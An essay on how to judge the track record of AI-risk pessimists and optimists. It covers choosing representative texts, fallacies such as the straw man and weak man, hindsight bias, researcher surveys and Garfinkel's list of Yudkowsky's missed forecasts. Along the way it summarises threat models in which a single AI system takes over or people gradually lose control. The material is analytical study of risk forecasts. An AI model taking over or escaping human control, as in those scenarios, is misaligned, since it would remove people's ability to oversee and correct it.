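# Choosing representative texts when judging what AI risk pessimists and optimists predicted

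## The two camps and the choices behind a verdict on them

In a lecture on artificial intelligence (AI), Wilks (2019) traces worries about thinking machines to Alan Turing, who warned in 1951 that a machine able to think might do it better than we do, and to I. J. Good, who wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965. A risk pessimist is someone who, at the time of writing, thought advanced AI fairly likely to cause a catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. A risk optimist thought such a catastrophe unlikely, for whatever reason. Before 2020, both camps wrote mostly about machines that did not exist. Now that AI systems write software and solve open problems in mathematics, commentators go back to those writings and declare that one camp was right. But a camp is only a set of people who share a position, some of whom never saw themselves as a group.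 Anyone judging a camp therefore has to choose which authors, texts and passages represent it, and different choices can produce opposite verdicts.

Bregman (2026), in *Yes, you should panic about AI*, asks readers to picture two groups of experts, one that sounds reasonable but has been wrong for over a decade and one that sounds insane but has been right for just as long. The first group calls AI a hoax, a con or a bubble, and the second thinks the world is heading for catastrophe.

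For the losing side, Bregman names Ed Zitron, a critic of the technology industry, and quotes claims that Zitron made in 2024 and 2025. For the winning side, he names Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote an essay called "What 2026 Looks Like" and later led the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI kills most of humanity. Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) dates the essay to August 2021. All of these texts are less than six years old, so they cannot support a claim about more than a decade. Bregman does credit people who "called it right a decade ago", and says they looked at a graph of AI progress and assumed that the line would keep rising exponentially. But Kokotajlo, the forecaster he uses as the example, made his predictions later.

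Fifteen months before Bregman, David Sacks had declared the opposite. Sacks was then the White House special adviser for AI and crypto, as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported. He began his post, which Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints with approval, by saying that the "Doomer narratives" were wrong. He said the doomers had predicted that the leading AI model would improve itself, leave its rivals far behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. Sacks answered that the leading models had similar scores on performance tests, that companies kept overtaking one another, and that models were growing more specialised. He did not quote any pessimist or cite any text.

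These two verdicts conflict less than they seem to. Bregman credits the pessimists with expecting steady exponential growth, while Sacks faults them for expecting one system to pull suddenly ahead of the rest. Someone could have predicted the first without the second. Whether the pessimists of, say, 2012 had committed to either prediction depends on which of them one reads.

### How dangerous, and how fast

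The word "pessimist" conflates how dangerous advanced AI would be with how fast AI would advance. Someone who doubted that powerful AI would come soon, or at all, is a capability skeptic. Capability skeptics were often risk optimists too, since powerful AI can't hurt anyone if nobody can build it, but a person can hold either view without the other.

An exchange from the autumn of 2026 shows how easily an argument slides between views about danger and views about pace. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) recalls expressing doubt about AI doom, a view about danger, in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replies in part with remarks Pinker made in 2019, 2022 and 2023 about whether AI would keep getting more capable, which are views about pace. This is a fair answer to an optimist who felt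 safe because he expected progress to stall, but it does not address one who felt safe for some other reason.

*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates the direction in which AI is heading from the speed and scale of the change. Within speed, it also matters whether a forecaster meant "soon" or "suddenly". The economist Robin Hanson made this distinction in 2017 on his blog, Overcoming Bias, when he described the "foom" scenario. In this scenario, a small team finds a big improvement to the design of its AI system, and the improved system helps the team find further improvements while everyone else advances much less. Within hours to months, this one system can outdo the rest of the world combined at some key task, such as stealing resources or making itself smarter, and in effect it takes over. Hanson wrote that to believe in foom, one must think that a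 project tiny on a global scale could outrun all the others combined, not just that machines will one day, or even soon, be far smarter than people.

Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who shared the blog with him at the time, argued over this scenario from late 2008 and debated live in June 2011. LessWrong, a web forum, recommends that newcomers to this Foom debate start with the e-book that collects it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, published the e-book in 2013. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, which is one reason scorers so often treat its writings as the pessimists' own.

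Yudkowsky belongs at the dangerous end of one axis and the sudden end of the other, and neither placement depends on his predicting an early date. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, Hanson recalled the argument that if the explosion comes without warning and nobody can steer it afterwards, people must prepare beforehand, and that they must start now because they cannot tell how long they have. The subtitle of Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, makes his current position clear. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, look back on that book's first year. Neither text can show what he predicted in 2008.

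The philosopher Nick Bostrom holds views close to his. Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking praised Bostrom's best-seller *Superintelligence* (2014), as Wilks notes, and Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, reviews it as a study of the risks AI may pose to human civilization. Hanson complained in 2017 that even Bostrom's book "basically just assumes" foom.

Hanson is harder to place. He took powerful machine intelligence very seriously. His George Mason University staff profile, *Robin D. Hanson*, lists his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, whose subtitle includes the phrase "when robots rule the Earth". In the 2019 interview he said that AI would be "a big fraction of the world when it shows up", but he put that at least a century away, perhaps several, and thought that many people overestimated the chance of a sudden takeover. Fast progress since then is evidence against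 his timeline, but it is much weaker evidence about whether one system can outpace everybody else.

Hanson counts as an optimist only under some definitions of catastrophe. In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanania reports that Hanson expects artificial life to conquer the earth eventually, under rulers quite unlike us. Hanania still considers him much more optimistic than Yudkowsky, partly because Hanson does not guarantee that anything will happen in our lifetime. In the 2017 post, Hanson compared this loss of control to the way parents have always lost control of the world to their children, a problem he thought "not obviously worth solving". A reader who regards the slow replacement of humanity as a catastrophe would class him as a pessimist.

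The roboticist Rodney Brooks was skeptical on both counts. Brooks (2017) complained of "hysteria" about how powerful AI and robots would become and how quickly, and praised a newspaper article that argued against AI as an existential threat. In MIT Technology Review's version of the essay, excerpted in Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017), he listed AI that "might try to destroy us" among the things he said would not happen. Brooks and Hanson are both risk optimists, but Brooks's doubts about near-term AI are a poor guide to what Hanson thought a world full of machine minds would be like.

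### From a camp to a score

Anyone who scores a camp's predictions makes eight choices, usually without stating them. Several examples below come from *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, a 2026 review of a single skeptic by the engineer Dan Luu, who describes his method in unusual detail.

1. Who belongs to the camp. The scorer may draw the border with one question and deliver the verdict on another, as when people who called AI a bubble stand in for everyone who thought it safe.

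2. Which authors speak for it. An author chosen as the exemplar, the one who stands for the whole camp, may be famous without being typical. Luu picked Zitron as the most widely cited AI skeptic he had seen, which is a good reason to check Zitron's record and a weak one for extending the result to other skeptics. It helps if the scorer publishes a sampling frame, meaning the list from which the authors came, because readers can then see who was left out.

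3. Which years count. Late texts get credit for foresight when their authors had already watched part of the future arrive.

4. Which texts go into the corpus, the body of writing from which the predictions come. A blog post dashed off in an afternoon and a book revised over years may commit their author to different things. The Foom debate e-book alone, by Hanson and Yudkowsky, has some sixty chapters.

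5. Which passages to take from them. This is where cherry-picking is easiest: choosing examples because they support a conclusion, so that they overstate the evidence for it. Luu had seen a list of Zitron's failures on a forum for AI enthusiasts and could not tell whether its compiler had selected fairly. So he asked ChatGPT for a list of predictions without asking for right or wrong ones, and then went to the posts themselves. In some cases he concluded that ChatGPT had misread them.

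6. What prediction the passage makes. A scorer can drop a condition or an alternative. The forum list counted as a failure Zitron's claim that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, would collapse within 12 to 24 months. Luu found that Zitron had written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money.

7. How to mark it. Two markers can disagree wildly about the same words. Admirers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil credit him with 86% accuracy, while Luu, going through the same predictions, arrived at 7%. The date of marking matters as well. Sacks conceded in August 2025 that the picture could change, and by November 2026 Bregman could cite an investigation by the research group METR which found that the AI company Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with roughly 80% of the speed-up coming from AI itself. That bears on self-improvement,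 though not on whether one company will leave the others behind.

8. How to weight and add up the marks. A claim repeated in twenty posts can count once or twenty times. In an earlier review of futurists Luu read whole books and generally stopped when an author began to repeat himself; with Zitron, he says, that rule would have ended the exercise after a few predictions. He also threw out claims that nothing could falsify and claims that were bound to come true, and each such removal changes the percentage at the end.

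Care at the later steps cannot make up for a bad choice at an earlier one. Bregman reports that all but one of the 26 Zitron predictions Luu examined were wrong. Even if every one of those judgments is right, the result covers only one man's writing in the mid-2020s, and extending it to what Hanson or Brooks wrote before 2020 would take a separate argument. Luu recognizes a similar limit when Zitron's defenders point to enthusiasts who were also wrong. He answers that the enthusiasts' mistakes do not make Zitron any less wrong.

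### Why the years before 2020 are hard

Earlier writing contains fewer predictions that a scorer can check. Brooks is an exception, since he published a table of dated predictions on 1 January 2018. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* reprints them, including one that no robot would seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. But the table covers driverless cars, robotics and space flight, so it tests his sense of how fast technology advances and includes little about danger.

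The pessimists' case was mostly argument. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews recalls a 2015 effective altruism conference where AI risk dominated the conversation. OpenAI did not exist yet, and nobody had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, so the case for taking AI seriously had to rest on a priori reasoning and extrapolation. Much of that reasoning was conditional: if a system could redesign itself, certain things would follow. A scorer can check whether the condition has been met, but can't judge the rest of the claim until it has. An undated warning of catastrophe is just as hard to score, because a quiet decade doesn't refute it and impressive progress doesn't confirm it.

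Even well-informed readers at the time disagreed about what the arguments said. Hanson told AI Impacts that he had read a post by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as a claim about agency failure, the old problem of getting an agent to serve the person it works for, made worse because the agent is very smart. Christiano replied that he had made no such claim. A scorer working years later from a quoted paragraph should expect difficulty too, since Hanson could not settle the meaning of a new post even though he had debated these questions for over a decade and its author was available to respond.

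The camp kept changing. Hanson remembered Yudkowsky as "one of the few people" who talked about AI risk in the early days of their blog, but by 2017 he thought the subject had become "something of an industry", too large for him to follow. Many people now associated with the camp joined along the way. When Matthews met Amanda Askell and Buck Shlegeris at the 2015 conference, Askell was working on a philosophy doctorate, Shlegeris was a software engineer at PayPal, and neither yet worked on AI safety full-time. Askell went on to shape the personality of Anthropic's model Claude, and Shlegeris founded the safety organisation Redwood Research. A scorer who works backwards from today's prominent members will find people who became prominent in the decade after the conference, partly because their bet on AI succeeded. Starting from a list drawn up in 2010 gives a much smaller group, in which Yudkowsky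 is a major figure.

The reasons changed too. By 2019 Hanson had the impression that more people were distancing themselves from foom, although he had not heard as many replacement arguments for working on the problem early. Matthews now trusts this community far more than he did, but still describes "a vast amount of internal disagreement." Hanson asked people who thought AI risk was large what percentage of those who agreed with them did so for the same reasons. Without some idea of that figure, a scorer who refutes one pessimist's argument cannot tell how many other pessimists share it.

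## What makes a text representative: typical, influential, official or strongest

People may call a text representative of a camp because it is typical, influential, official or the camp's strongest. Hanson wanted to know how typical an argument is, meaning how many people who share its conclusion also share its reasons. All four descriptions need a date, because a text that fitted a camp in 2014 may have stopped fitting it by 2019.

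- A text is typical of a camp if its claims are close to what most members believed at the time.
- A text is influential if readers or funders acted on it, so that without it they would have decided differently.
- A text is official if an organisation published it as its own view.
- A text is the strongest if it makes the best case for the camp's position that anyone had made by that date.

It is easier to say whether a claim is typical than whether a whole text is. Suppose that 70% of a camp's members accept each of three claims, and that accepting one claim doesn't make a person more or less likely to accept another. An essay that makes all three claims would state the majority view on every point, but only about 34% of the camp (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) would agree with all of it. A book makes hundreds of claims, so a scorer does better to ask whether a passage is typical. Also, most people with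 an opinion about AI never publish it, and those who do are probably surer of themselves than the rest.

A text is influential if it changed what people thought or did, and sales or praise are only rough signs of that. A donor who made up their mind years ago may cite a famous book simply because it is famous.

Only organisations have official texts, since nobody can speak for a whole camp. Even then, an organisation doesn't necessarily endorse everything it publishes. MIRI's e-book of the Foom debate, for example, contains both sides, so MIRI cannot have meant the whole book as its own view.

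### The pessimists' texts in 2014 and 2019

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is the obvious influential text of 2014, and there is some evidence that it changed what researchers did. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, who surveyed machine-learning researchers for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), cited the book when explaining the idea of human-level AI they were trying to define, and thanked Bostrom for inspiring the work. But the book came out in the middle of 2014, so anyone who gave money to MIRI before then was acting on older writing, much of it Yudkowsky's.

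The strongest text of that year may be a much shorter comment that the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote for the website Edge. Russell argued that a machine will pursue the objective people give it, and that if the objective leaves out something they care about, the machine may push that thing to an extreme while optimising the rest. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues summarise the worry in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* as "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Russell's argument does not require one system to become more capable than the rest of the world.

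In 2016 Grace and colleagues showed some of their respondents an excerpt from Russell's argument, and 70% thought it pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance. They also asked about the intelligence explosion, the idea that AI able to do AI research would sharply accelerate progress. Half of those who judged that argument gave it at most a 40% chance of being broadly correct, and 29% gave it more than 60%. The two questions used different scales, and an argument can be strong without being popular. Still, the same profession received Russell's argument much better than the intelligence explosion argument, so a scorer who picks the latter as the pessimists' best makes their case look harder to defend than it needs to.

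MIRI's official text for 2014 would be the technical research agenda that Soares and Benja Fallenstein wrote for it that December. It describes problems to solve before anyone builds a machine smarter than people, and contains few predictions that a scorer could check. A typical text is harder to identify, because finding one would take a poll of the pessimists themselves, and the best-known polls of the time were of AI experts.

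By 2019, the typical, influential, official and strongest texts were no longer the same. *Superintelligence* probably remained the influential text, since donors and researchers who had acted on it were still carrying out their plans. But it may have become less typical, if Hanson was right that more people were distancing themselves from foom. MIRI had announced in November 2018 that it would keep most of its new research private by default, which left outsiders with less official writing to judge. There were at least two candidates for the strongest text: Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which developed the 2014 argument, and the post by Christiano that Hanson had misread, which described people losing control gradually.

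Sacks criticized the "doomers" on the grounds that no model had pulled far ahead of its rivals. That counts against anyone who had predicted foom, but it counts little against Russell's comment or Christiano's post, because neither depends on a single runaway system.

### Straw men, weak men, hollow men and nutpicking

Philosophers who study bad arguments have named several ways of making an opponent look worse than they are. In a straw man, a critic changes what the opponent said and then refutes the altered version. *Don't Feed The Trolls* (Aikin and Casey 2014) gives an example about job interviews at a philosophers' conference. Philo reports that many people want to amend the system because it is expensive and stressful. Sophia rejects their suggestions on the grounds that completely abandoning the system would be undesirable. The forum list of Zitron's failures similarly changed his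 prediction about OpenAI by leaving out half of it.

A critic can also mislead while quoting everybody correctly. In *Two Forms of the Straw Man*, Talisse and Aikin (2006) proposed a selection form of the fallacy alongside this "representation form". *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (2008) explains that the critic selects a relatively weak opponent and so misrepresents the strength of the opposition, or the state of the debate as a whole. The weak man is one of the weakest views actually held on the other side, treated as if it were that side's case. The 2008 paper also considers whether philosophy professors commit this fallacy in ordinary teaching. If they do, it can happen without any intent to deceive. A scorer could also commit it by picking the pessimist with the clearest and most quotable predictions.

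*Straw Men, Weak Men, and Hollow Men* (Aikin and Casey, 2011) added a third form, the hollow man, which is an invented position that no real opponent holds. The critic usually attributes it to unnamed people, as in "some say that AI will hate us". Sacks named no pessimist either, but foom had real defenders, so he was not attacking a hollow man. Whether he was attacking a weak man depends on how strong the case for foom was compared with the pessimists' other arguments.

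"Nutpicking", a more informal term that the blogger Kevin Drum helped to popularise in 2006, means searching for the silliest people on the other side, often in blog comments, and presenting them as normal. It differs from the weak man, which depends on which argument the critic answers rather than whom the critic quotes. Presenting an anonymous commenter who expected robots to kill everyone by 2018 as a typical pessimist would be nutpicking. A critic could use a careless passage in Bostrom's book as a weak man, although Bostrom is far from the fringe.

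Critics can still legitimately discuss a weak argument. Aikin and Casey hold that each of their three forms has cases that are not fallacious. A critic who wants to know how reliable pessimists are has to deal with a weak argument if most pessimists believed it, or if a foundation spent its money because of it. The mistake is to refute the weak argument and then announce that the whole position has failed.

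Readers have trouble spotting the fault because they would need to know what the other side thinks. According to Aikin and Casey's chapter *Straw man* (2017), such arguments have lasting effects on the communities they convince. People who know the pessimists only through a hostile list of quotations, or the optimists only through Bregman's quotations from Zitron, cannot tell what the compiler left out.

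A scorer can also be too generous. Aikin and Casey (2016), in *Straw Men, Iron Men, and Argumentative Virtue*, describe an "iron man" fallacy, in which someone inappropriately rebuilds the opposition's argument in a stronger form. A scorer would commit it by reading a vague warning from 2008 as a forecast of the language models that appeared later, crediting the author with a prediction that a reader in 2008 could not have found in the text.

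### Choosing between the strongest and the typical text

Someone who wants to know whether advanced AI is dangerous should read the strongest text. Refuting a bad argument for a claim shows very little about the claim, because a better argument may succeed. For this purpose, it does not matter how many pessimists had heard of Russell's comment in 2014, or whether Russell believed any of it.

The strongest text is a misleading guide to whether the pessimists' next forecast can be trusted, because that depends on how reliable pessimists are as a group. One pupil's full marks don't show that the whole class is good at arithmetic. To judge the group, readers need the predictions its members typically made, including the dull and mistaken ones.

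Someone reviewing decisions made in 2015 needs the influential text. If a donor funded safety research because of Bostrom's book, the quality of the donor's reasoning depends on that book and what the donor took from it, not on a stronger essay the donor never read. A critic who wants to hold MIRI accountable for what it said needs an official text, one that MIRI published as its own view.

Commentators who say the pessimists "were right" are usually asking readers to take those people more seriously from now on. That is a claim about reliability, so it should be judged using typical texts. A reasonable objection is that journalists and ministers seldom hear from the typical pessimist. They hear from Yudkowsky or Bostrom, and it would be useful to know how well the people they hear from have done. That justifies scoring famous writers, as Luu did with Zitron, but the result should not be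 presented as the whole camp's record.

The strongest text can also be hard to score. A careful author qualifies the argument and avoids giving dates, as Russell did, which makes the argument better but gives a scorer fewer claims to check. The easiest predictions to check often come from people who were bolder than their evidence allowed. A scorer who needs clear hits and misses will therefore tend to choose texts that may be neither the strongest nor the most typical.

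### How hindsight picks the strongest text

Most people who look for the strongest text of 2014 already know what happened afterwards. An argument whose predictions came true seems perceptive to them, and its mistakes seem minor. A scorer may sincerely believe they are judging the reasoning when they are choosing by the outcome. With enough authors to choose from, this can produce an impressive text even if all of them were guessing.

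Imagine 20 authors who each answer five yes-or-no questions about the future by tossing a coin. A given author gets all five right with probability (1/2)^5, which is 1/32, and so misses at least one with probability 31/32. The chance that every one of the 20 misses at least one is (31/32)^20, or about 53%. The chance that at least one author has a perfect record is therefore

1 − (31/32)^20 ≈ 47%.

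If the scorer accepts four right answers out of five, the chance of finding such an author rises to about 98%. An author with a perfect record still has only a 50% chance of getting a sixth question right.

The same calculation also gives a 47% chance that at least one author gets all five questions wrong, so a critic can find an author who was entirely wrong as easily as an admirer can find one who was entirely right. Selecting examples from a single author's work has the same problem, as with the examples of Yudkowsky's mistakes that the researcher Ben Garfinkel compiled.

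Real authors do not guess independently, because they read one another. Suppose the 20 authors form four groups of five, and everyone in a group uses the same coin tosses. The chance of at least one perfect record falls to 1 − (31/32)^4, about 12%. But when one group has a perfect record, all five of its members share it, and they look like a school of thought that foresaw what would happen.

A perfect record is still some evidence that an author knows the answers. If one of the 20 really knows them and the other 19 toss coins, a scorer who picks at random among the perfect records will find the one who knows about 75% of the time. But a scorer looking at one perfect record cannot tell whether the group contained anyone who knew. The scorer can find out by giving the author new questions, or avoid the problem by choosing the author before looking at the answers.

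### Surveys as a measure of what was typical

A survey avoids some of these problems because it collects opinions before anyone knows the outcome and counts the unremarkable ones along with the rest. The survey closest in time to *Superintelligence* is *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by some point between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075.

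But who were the experts? Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, pointed out that only 29 of the 170 respondents came from a list of the 100 most cited authors in AI. Walsh suspected that researchers who were not working on general intelligence would be more cautious, and ran a larger survey of AI and robotics experts. Their median dates were 2061 for the AI experts and 2065 for the roboticists. (Oren Etzioni's survey of AI fellows is hard to compare with either, because Etzioni asked about superintelligence.)

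The survey by Grace and colleagues has a clearer sampling frame. They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) responded. The researchers answered in May and June 2016, before the transformer existed, so their answers are a useful record of opinion in the field before 2020.

Grace and colleagues defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three points on a curve, for instance the years by which they thought the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. The averaged curve gave a 10% chance within nine years and a 50% chance within 45 years, or by 2061.

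They also asked how such machines would affect humanity in the long run. The median respondent gave a 20% chance to an extremely good outcome and 25% to a good one, against 10% for a bad outcome and 5% for an extremely bad one, "e.g., human extinction". So the typical machine-learning researcher of 2016 thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one, but put the risk of catastrophe higher than most people would accept in daily life.

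Three later surveys asked similar questions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of conference authors from late 2019, and Grace and colleagues ran new rounds in 2022 and 2023. They expanded the 2023 round from two publication venues to six.

| Year of survey | People who took part | Even chance of human-level AI by | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome |
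|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2019 | 524 | 2060 | 2% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |

The date by which researchers expected powerful AI hardly moved for six years, then came 13 years closer in little more than one, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The median chance they gave to an extremely bad outcome was the same in 2023 as in 2016. The expected date was therefore a misleading sign of how worried researchers were.

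A typical forecast date depends partly on how the survey words its questions and how the answers are combined. In 2016, Grace and colleagues found that people gave machines a 50% chance of taking over every task within 45 years, but those asked about every occupation instead gave the same chance within 122 years, though the two questions are logically almost the same. Forecasts also varied by where people had studied, as those with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected human-level AI in 30 years and those with degrees from North America in 74. In the 2023 round, people who named a year for each probability gave an average of 17 years, while people who named a probability for each year gave an average of 34. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that fitting curves to the answers and combining those curves both require judgment.

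People worried about AI may also have been keener to take part. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this in 2016 by leaving the survey's topic out of the invitation, and they compared respondents with a sample of non-respondents. Respondents had fewer citations and fewer years in the field (an average of 8.6, against 11.1 for non-respondents), but neither seniority nor citations predicted when a person expected human-level AI.

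AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the surveys offers a better test for the 2023 round. The median chance given for human extinction or something similarly bad was 5%, both among all respondents and among those who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so enthusiasts for AI safety cannot have produced that figure. It is harder to correct for who chooses to become an AI researcher. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Someone who expected AI to fail, or to end in disaster, might have chosen other work.

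Even a perfect survey of researchers would not show what either camp believed, because researchers are not a camp and their answers don't divide them neatly into two. In the 2023 round, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance and 38% gave it at least 10%, so the share of "pessimists" changes by 20 points depending on the threshold. Among those who thought good outcomes likelier than bad ones, nearly half still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. In addition, 55% said that other people's concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Some respondents must have held this view while also giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and they would not fit easily into either camp.

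The survey answers give few reasons. A researcher who wrote "5%" may have had Russell's argument in mind, or a war fought with AI weapons, or nothing specific. According to AI Impacts, some respondents mentioned disasters other than extinction in their written comments. In 2016 a third of those asked had thought only a little or very little about when human-level AI might arrive. The respondents' median is a fair baseline for what the profession expected, and a scorer can check whether Bostrom or Brooks did better. But it can't show whether *Superintelligence* was typical of people who had made AI risk their main subject, since most respondents had not.

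Surveys of people closer to the pessimists produce very different estimates depending on whom they include. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study of 15 existential risk specialists, whose median estimate was a 4.75% chance that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who had chosen to attend an event at Harvard put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at around 50% before it began. The questions differ, and neither group is a sample of the pessimist camp. But Yudkowsky would look extreme to a scorer who took the specialists as typical, and much less so to one who used the Harvard audience.

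A recent survey can't replace an old one as evidence of what people used to think. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey want to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. When Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 what pace would make people most optimistic about humanity's future, only 35% chose a slower one. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores forecasts by people who expect human-level AI by 2040 and think the consequences might be horrible, views that are fairly common in the AI safety community. Their median forecasts for tests of AI research ability were mostly accurate, which is good evidence of how well such people predicted a single year of progress. But Epoch AI describes them, in simplified terms, as junior AI professionals,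 and few of them can have been writing about AI risk in 2014.

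## Cherry-picked examples and how much they prove

Unlike someone running a survey, a critic who goes through one author's old writing usually keeps only the striking predictions, and readers have to decide how much a few embarrassing quotations should count. The list in Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (June 2022) is a good test case because he admitted to being selective. He gave six examples of what he saw as Yudkowsky's mistakes under a heading that called them "cherry-picked", and he told readers that a fuller review would surely make Yudkowsky look better.

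Two months earlier, Yudkowsky had published an essay arguing that AI would almost certainly kill everyone and that people could only hope to "die with dignity". Garfinkel thought many readers were accepting this because of who had written it. He concluded only that nobody should defer to Yudkowsky about AI risk more than to any other smart person who had thought about it for a long time. Garfinkel himself put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to mid single-digit percentage, which he called extremely high. His post is therefore about Yudkowsky's reliability, which is a separate question from whether Yudkowsky speaks for other pessimists.

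### The six examples

In an essay he last updated in 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology, which would let people build things atom by atom, would arrive "no later than 2010". He thought somebody would almost certainly misuse it, and he wanted superintelligent AI to arrive first. As Garfinkel understands it, this race was a large part of the reason for founding the institute that became MIRI, which at first set out to build advanced AI itself. The technology didn't arrive by 2010, so by 2022 his forecast of the date had clearly failed. This doesn't show that his warning about extinction was wrong, because the warning depended on people having nanotechnology.

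The other clear miss dates from 2001, when Yudkowsky expected his small team to build an AI that surpassed human abilities between 2005 and 2020, most likely in about 2008 or 2010. The institute also announced a programming language called Flare and promised in its documentation that it would solve problems no other language could realistically solve. Neither the AI nor the promised solutions followed. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, pointed out under Garfinkel's post that Yudkowsky had called the dates "only a guess" in the original passage. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, defended Yudkowsky on most other points but called it "very dumb" to have believed that the institute's first untested idea would work.

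Garfinkel described his next three examples as "somewhat disputable". One comes from the Foom debate, where Yudkowsky imagined a small team taking some new insights into its basement and building an AI able to reprogram itself. Garfinkel thought that the huge amounts of computing power and data behind modern AI counted against this picture. He also wrote that Yudkowsky, when Hanson pressed him, had suggested that economic output might grow by twenty orders of magnitude (a factor of 10^20) in not much more than a week. A footnote quotes Yudkowsky, who first says that the figure "doesn't sound right" except at the tail end of the process, and who allows some years of work before the critical point. Garfinkel fairly argued that the prediction would be extreme even at ten orders of magnitude, but a reader who skips the footnote will think Yudkowsky's forecast was bolder than it was.

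In 2022, Garfinkel thought this prediction would very likely fail. It had not failed yet, though, and Habryka and Bensinger both still expected a sudden jump in AI's abilities.

Another disputed example concerns Yudkowsky's confidence in the early 2010s, when he recalls putting the chance of doom at around 50%. Garfinkel argued that the case for AI risk had large gaps at the time and relied on a fast "takeoff", a very rapid rise from ordinary to overwhelming ability. Habryka answered that the argument works whether the rise takes a week or several years. Garfinkel replied that *Superintelligence* spends two chapters on fast takeoff and the power it might give one project before claiming that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal. Later events could not settle this disagreement, because it was about what premises the old argument needed.

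The "coherence arguments" are also hard to score. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices obey a few consistency rules acts as if they were maximising the expected value of some quantity, called utility. Some writers inferred that a highly intelligent AI would be consistent in this way and would therefore pursue a single goal relentlessly, which would make it dangerous. Yudkowsky opened an introductory talk in 2016 with a coherence argument. Garfinkel, citing the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, thought later critics had shown that such arguments imply little or nothing about real AI systems.

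Shah then replied in the same comment thread that he rejected only that particular chain of reasoning. He wrote that people build AI to get things done, so AI systems will probably have goals that are separate from their beliefs, and bad goals could be disastrous. He found this version more convincing and thought the 2016 talk could have been a compressed form of it. Shah had thus partly withdrawn his support from the critic who had relied on him as an authority.

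The last example is the claim that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken these mistakes into account. Habryka replied that Yudkowsky had disowned his early opinions many times, and could hardly admit errors in arguments he still believed. Bensinger pointed to Yudkowsky's 20,000-word series about his early errors, which includes "The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth". Garfinkel had already said that these writings mainly explain why Yudkowsky took so long to worry about misaligned AI, and do not address why his forecasts about technology had failed.

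By the time Garfinkel wrote, events had settled only two of his six examples, both from 1999 to 2001, so saying that he "found six failed predictions" overstates the number by a factor of three. Three others were disagreements about arguments or about a future that had not arrived, and a reader who sides with Yudkowsky would count them in his favour. The sixth, the complaint that Yudkowsky had not admitted his mistakes, adds little because it depends on the other five being mistakes.

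### Old texts and bold authors

Habryka compared the nanotechnology example to digging up somebody's high-school essays. At that age, he had believed that any nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode in a given year. Bensinger added that Yudkowsky wrote most of the essay at 17. Garfinkel, who had mentioned Yudkowsky's age in the post, did not accept the comparison. He argued that few teenagers conclude that a new technology will probably kill everyone within about a decade and then devote years to preventing it. He also argued that Yudkowsky's old belief closely resembled the one Garfinkel was questioning, since both gave a very high chance of doom from a technology that did not exist yet.

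Garfinkel also had to use old texts because forecasts about transformative technology take decades to resolve, and he needed some that clearly had. His sample is therefore Yudkowsky's earliest work, which may be good evidence of Yudkowsky's temperament but is weaker evidence of how well he forecast at 35.

Another commenter observed that disowning a prediction doesn't remove it from the record. Habryka made the better point that a person who visibly learns from a mistake is less likely to repeat it. A disavowal is therefore evidence about future forecasts, though how much depends on what the person learned. Yudkowsky has said that he would not have predicted AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, and that he lost money betting against how fast it would improve. In this case he expected technology to move more slowly than it did. The misses on Garfinkel's list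 were in the opposite direction, so a reader who had seen only those six examples would not have guessed that Yudkowsky also made this kind of mistake.

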